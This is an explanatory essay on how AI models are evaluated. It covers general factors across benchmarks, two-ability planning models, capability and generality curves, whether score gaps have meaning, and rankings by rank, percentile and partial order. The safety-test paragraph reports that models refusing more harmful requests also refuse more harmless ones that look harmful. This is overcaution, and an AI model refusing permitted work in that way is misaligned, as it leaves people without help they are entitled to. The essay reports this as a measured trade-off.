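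Krakauer stresses that a general factor can summarise a set of results without causing them. Models might do well on many benchmarks because they share one underlying ability, because they learned from similar data, or because newer models are better at most things. He tested the last explanation on 19 models and five benchmarks by subtracting the average improvement over time. The main factor's share fell from 90% to 77%, so the trend explains some, but far from all, of the agreement. Zhu made a similar adjustment, and the main factor's share of what the benchmarks have in common fell by 15 points, but the margin of error included no fall at all.

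Part of the agreement between tests comes from newer models beating older ones. A buyer can't count on that part, because buyers usually choose among models released at about the same time. Krakauer reports that the main factor accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among four models released since September 2024. He sees this as a sign that models are specialising, but four models are too few to support that. Their results can vary in at most three independent directions, so the main factor would account for at least a third of the variation even if the tests had nothing in common.

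Researchers often keep only the factors that are larger than random data would produce. Only one factor in Zhu's data passes this test, while *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) finds up to three in a different collection, the largest of which explains almost 70% of the variation. Zhu also tried to predict models' scores on a hidden benchmark of professional or agentic work from their other results. A simple average explained 77% of the variation and three factors explained 81%. The three factors lost this advantage with prediction methods based on decision trees, though these methods were less accurate overall. A single number therefore predicts most of the variation in models' scores on such benchmarks, and a few more numbers improve the prediction slightly.

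What a single number leaves out can still matter to someone with specialised needs. Ho and colleagues, who put many benchmarks on one scale, acknowledge that models differ in ways their scale can't represent. They cite an analysis of nearly the same data in which the second factor distinguished models that were strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics from other models. This pattern was common among Claude models.

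A large general factor also doesn't show what the tests have in common. *AGC-Bench* (2026) gives 83 models creative tasks in six domains, and one factor explains 81.5% of the variation in their scores. After the researchers removed the variation that a reasoning measure could predict, one factor still explained 77% of what was left. If that factor is a creative ability, a reasoning score would be a poor substitute for it. But the adjustment doesn't remove other influences that could raise a model's scores across the tasks, such as the advantages of being newer.

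A single score works badly for safety tests. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks, using 134 models with complete results. One factor explained 47% of the variation and three explained 77%. Models that refused more harmful requests tended to do worse on a benchmark of harmless requests that look harmful, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to either. A useless model that refuses nearly everything could therefore get the same average as a dangerous one that refuses almost nothing.

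### Two planning abilities

A total score can also rise steadily while one of the abilities behind it stays where it was. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave 1,040 planning questions of eight kinds to 11 open-weight models. They then fitted item response models with one to four abilities. In the version they preferred, an agent has two abilities, each question has a difficulty b for each ability, and success requires both:

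P(success) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) · σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Suppose both difficulties are 0. An agent with abilities of 3 and −1 succeeds 26% of the time, while one with abilities of 1 and 1 succeeds 53% of the time. If the formula added the abilities instead, both agents would have a total of 2 and succeed 88% of the time.

The two-ability formula predicted 86.1% of hidden results correctly, compared with 84.7% for a single ability, and it still did better after a penalty for its extra parameters. Huang and colleagues also rejected a formula that adds the two abilities, but it adds them in the same way for every question, which makes the sum equivalent to a single ability. Its failure is therefore not evidence against a model with two abilities where strength in one can partly make up for weakness in the other.

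One planning ability, called operational reasoning, is working out what an agent can do now and what each action would change. The other, called structural enumeration, is working out which situations an agent could ever reach and which steps every successful plan must include. Larger models and longer reasoning improved operational reasoning a great deal but hardly affected structural enumeration. Someone who looked only at the total score would conclude that planning as a whole was improving.

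An experiment provides stronger evidence for the distinction than the small gain in predictive accuracy does. When the researchers gave Qwen3.5-27B a complete and correct list of the reachable situations, its success on reachability questions rose from 57% to 70%. When the model had to write a program to produce the list, its success fell to 35%. In the fitted formula, the supplied list raised structural enumeration but did not detectably change operational reasoning. The largest models in the study had 27 billion parameters, so leading models may not have the same weakness.

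### Capability and generality

A general factor describes a group of agents, and adding many copies of one unusual agent to the group can change the factor. In 2021, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed describing each agent separately with two numbers. Both come from the agent characteristic curve, a plot of the agent's success rate ψ(h) against task difficulty h.

Capability is the area under the curve:

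capability = ∫ ψ(h) dh

An agent that always succeeds up to a difficulty of 5 and never beyond it has a capability of 5. Generality measures how close the curve comes to a sudden drop of this kind. If m is the average difficulty at which the agent succeeds,

spread = √(capability × (2m − capability))

generality = 1 ÷ spread

With a perfect drop, m is half the capability, so the spread is zero and generality is infinite. The table compares three agents on tasks with difficulties from 0 to 10:

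| Results | Capability | Average difficulty of successes | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always succeeds below 5, never above | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Succeeds half the time at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Never succeeds below 5, always above | 5 | 7.5 | 7.1 |

If the tasks are distributed evenly over the range, all three agents average a 50% success rate, but only the agent with no spread can be trusted with every easy task.

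A specialist has low generality because it fails easy tasks outside its field. But the measure doesn't distinguish a specialist that always succeeds in half of all fields from an erratic agent with a 50% chance of success on every task, since both have the flat curve in the table's middle row.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tested 496 people on 23 mazes. They rescaled generality so that 1 is a perfect drop in success as difficulty rises, 0 is a flat curve and −1 is success on only the hardest tasks. The average was 0.31, and 13% of people scored below zero because they did worse on easy mazes than on hard ones. The correlation between capability and generality was 0.03, so knowing one was almost no help in predicting the other. On letter series, two programs built around arithmetic progressions had high capability but were less general than most people. They solved some hard series of the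 kind they were built for but failed simple series with other patterns.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that evaluators should aim to measure generality instead of intelligence, because they can observe how widely a model succeeds without assuming that some hidden property explains it. They also point out that two models with the same average can have very different curves. But their definition of spread differs from the original:

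spread² = ∫ (h − m)² · ψ(h) dh

This formula measures the spread of an agent's successes around their average difficulty, and it gives strange results. The agent that succeeds only below difficulty 5 and the one that succeeds only above it both have a spread of 3.2, so they count as equally general. An agent that succeeds at everything up to difficulty 10 has a spread of 9.1 and counts as less general than either. Dhar and colleagues make a sound case for looking at the whole curve, but evaluators should use the original formula.

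Both versions of the score depend on how the difficulty scale is spaced. Suppose one agent completes every task that takes people up to 30 minutes, and another completes every task that takes them up to an hour. The second agent's capability is twice the first's if difficulty is measured in minutes, but only 20% higher if difficulty is measured as the number of doublings from one minute.

### Whether the size of a gap means anything

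Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that nobody can say which of these spacings is right. Lewis is looking for an interval scale, on which one unit means the same amount everywhere. Degrees Celsius are such a scale for temperature, since the step from 10 to 20 is as large as the step from 20 to 30, but Lewis thinks AI capability has none.

He argues that a score is two steps away from the ability people care about. The score has to reflect what the test measures, and that has to reflect the ability. Even if both links are loose, the score will usually rank two agents correctly. Someone who gets six out of ten on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets four, but we can't conclude that the first person is 50% better unless both links are almost exact.

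Lewis's best example is the 50% time horizon, which METR put at 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. If capability rose in proportion to minutes, this update would be a larger advance than everything from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5. In doublings, the advance is 1.3, compared with more than six from the first GPT-4 to Opus 4.5. Lewis suspects that people's completion times grow exponentially as tasks get harder for them, which would favour counting in doublings, but he doesn't think the data can settle the question.

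The spacing of scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index likewise depends on the assumed curve. Lewis notes that a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fits the benchmark results about as well as the usual S-shaped curve. Both the index and METR's time horizons show faster progress from about 2024. Many people take this agreement as confirmation that progress accelerated, but Lewis suggests another explanation: both measures switched at about that point to tests that demand more reasoning and seem to separate models more sharply, which would make steady progress look faster. He admits that his evidence is far from conclusive and would also fit a real acceleration.

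The strongest reply comes from the Rasch model. When the model fits, a gap in ability has a definite size, because it changes the odds of success by the same factor on every task. Lewis accepts this but objects that the model measures skill at answering the test's questions rather than the broader ability the questions are meant to represent.

For many decisions, though, success at the tasks is the right thing to measure. A company with 100 similar repairs can expect ten more successes from an agent with a 70% success rate than from one with 60%. Those ten repairs are worth as much to the company as the ten it would gain by going from 20% to 30%. Lewis's objection applies when someone treats a ten-point gain as an amount of general capability, or uses it to claim that AI progress is speeding up. He recommends asking about specific effects instead, and thinks economic measures such as revenue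 and employment are the least bad summary.

Some gaps can be compared without an interval scale. Lewis concedes that people can roughly order large differences. For example, the United States is much further from North Korea than from Iceland in how democratic it is. When one gap contains another, comparing them takes no judgement. On the Artificial Analysis index, Claude Haiku 5.5 scores 36, GPT-6.1 Sol 55 and Claude Opus 5.5 58. The gap from Haiku to Opus contains the gap from Haiku to Sol, so it is larger on any scale that keeps the models in this order. But the gap between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 doesn't contain the progress that came before it, so which is larger depends on the scale.

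### Profiles, percentiles and partial orders

An evaluator who distrusts the size of the gaps between scores could report only ranks or percentiles. These stay the same if someone stretches or squeezes the scale, but they depend on which other agents are in the comparison. Lewis imagines a developer with an unreleased model far ahead of its rivals. The top of the ranking moves up one place if the developer releases the model at once, but 100 places if it releases 100 small upgrades on the way, although the final model is the same.

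Averaging ranks across different kinds of task makes this worse. Agent C succeeds at 65% of both repairs and research tasks. Among A, B and C, each agent's average rank is 2, so they tie. Adding D changes the result:

| Agent | Repairs | Research | Average rank without D | Average rank with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 30% | 2 | 2 |
| B | 60% | 70% | 2 | 2.5 |
| C | 65% | 65% | 2 | 2.5 |
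| D | 85% | 25% | not included | 3 |

A now comes first, although D is worse than A at both kinds of task and nobody would choose it.

A partial order avoids this by ranking one agent above another only when it dominates. Adding D can't change how A, B and C compare, but it ranks only one of the six pairs, A above D. Dominance also becomes rarer as the number of tests grows. If two equally good agents took nine tests whose results were unrelated to one another, the chance that one of them would lead on all nine would be 1 in 256. Positive correlations between tests make dominance more likely, so a partial order is most informative when performance is close to one-dimensional. Limits on the weights can also make more pairs comparable. If everyone agrees that repairs deserve less than half the weight, B ranks above C, and C above A.

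A profile gives the success rate for each kind of task and leaves the weighting to the reader. It doesn't produce a winner, and each entry rests on fewer attempts than the total, so small differences between entries may be due to chance. But it is the best thing to publish alongside any single score, because readers can use it to calculate a total with their own weights, find the switching point or check for dominance.
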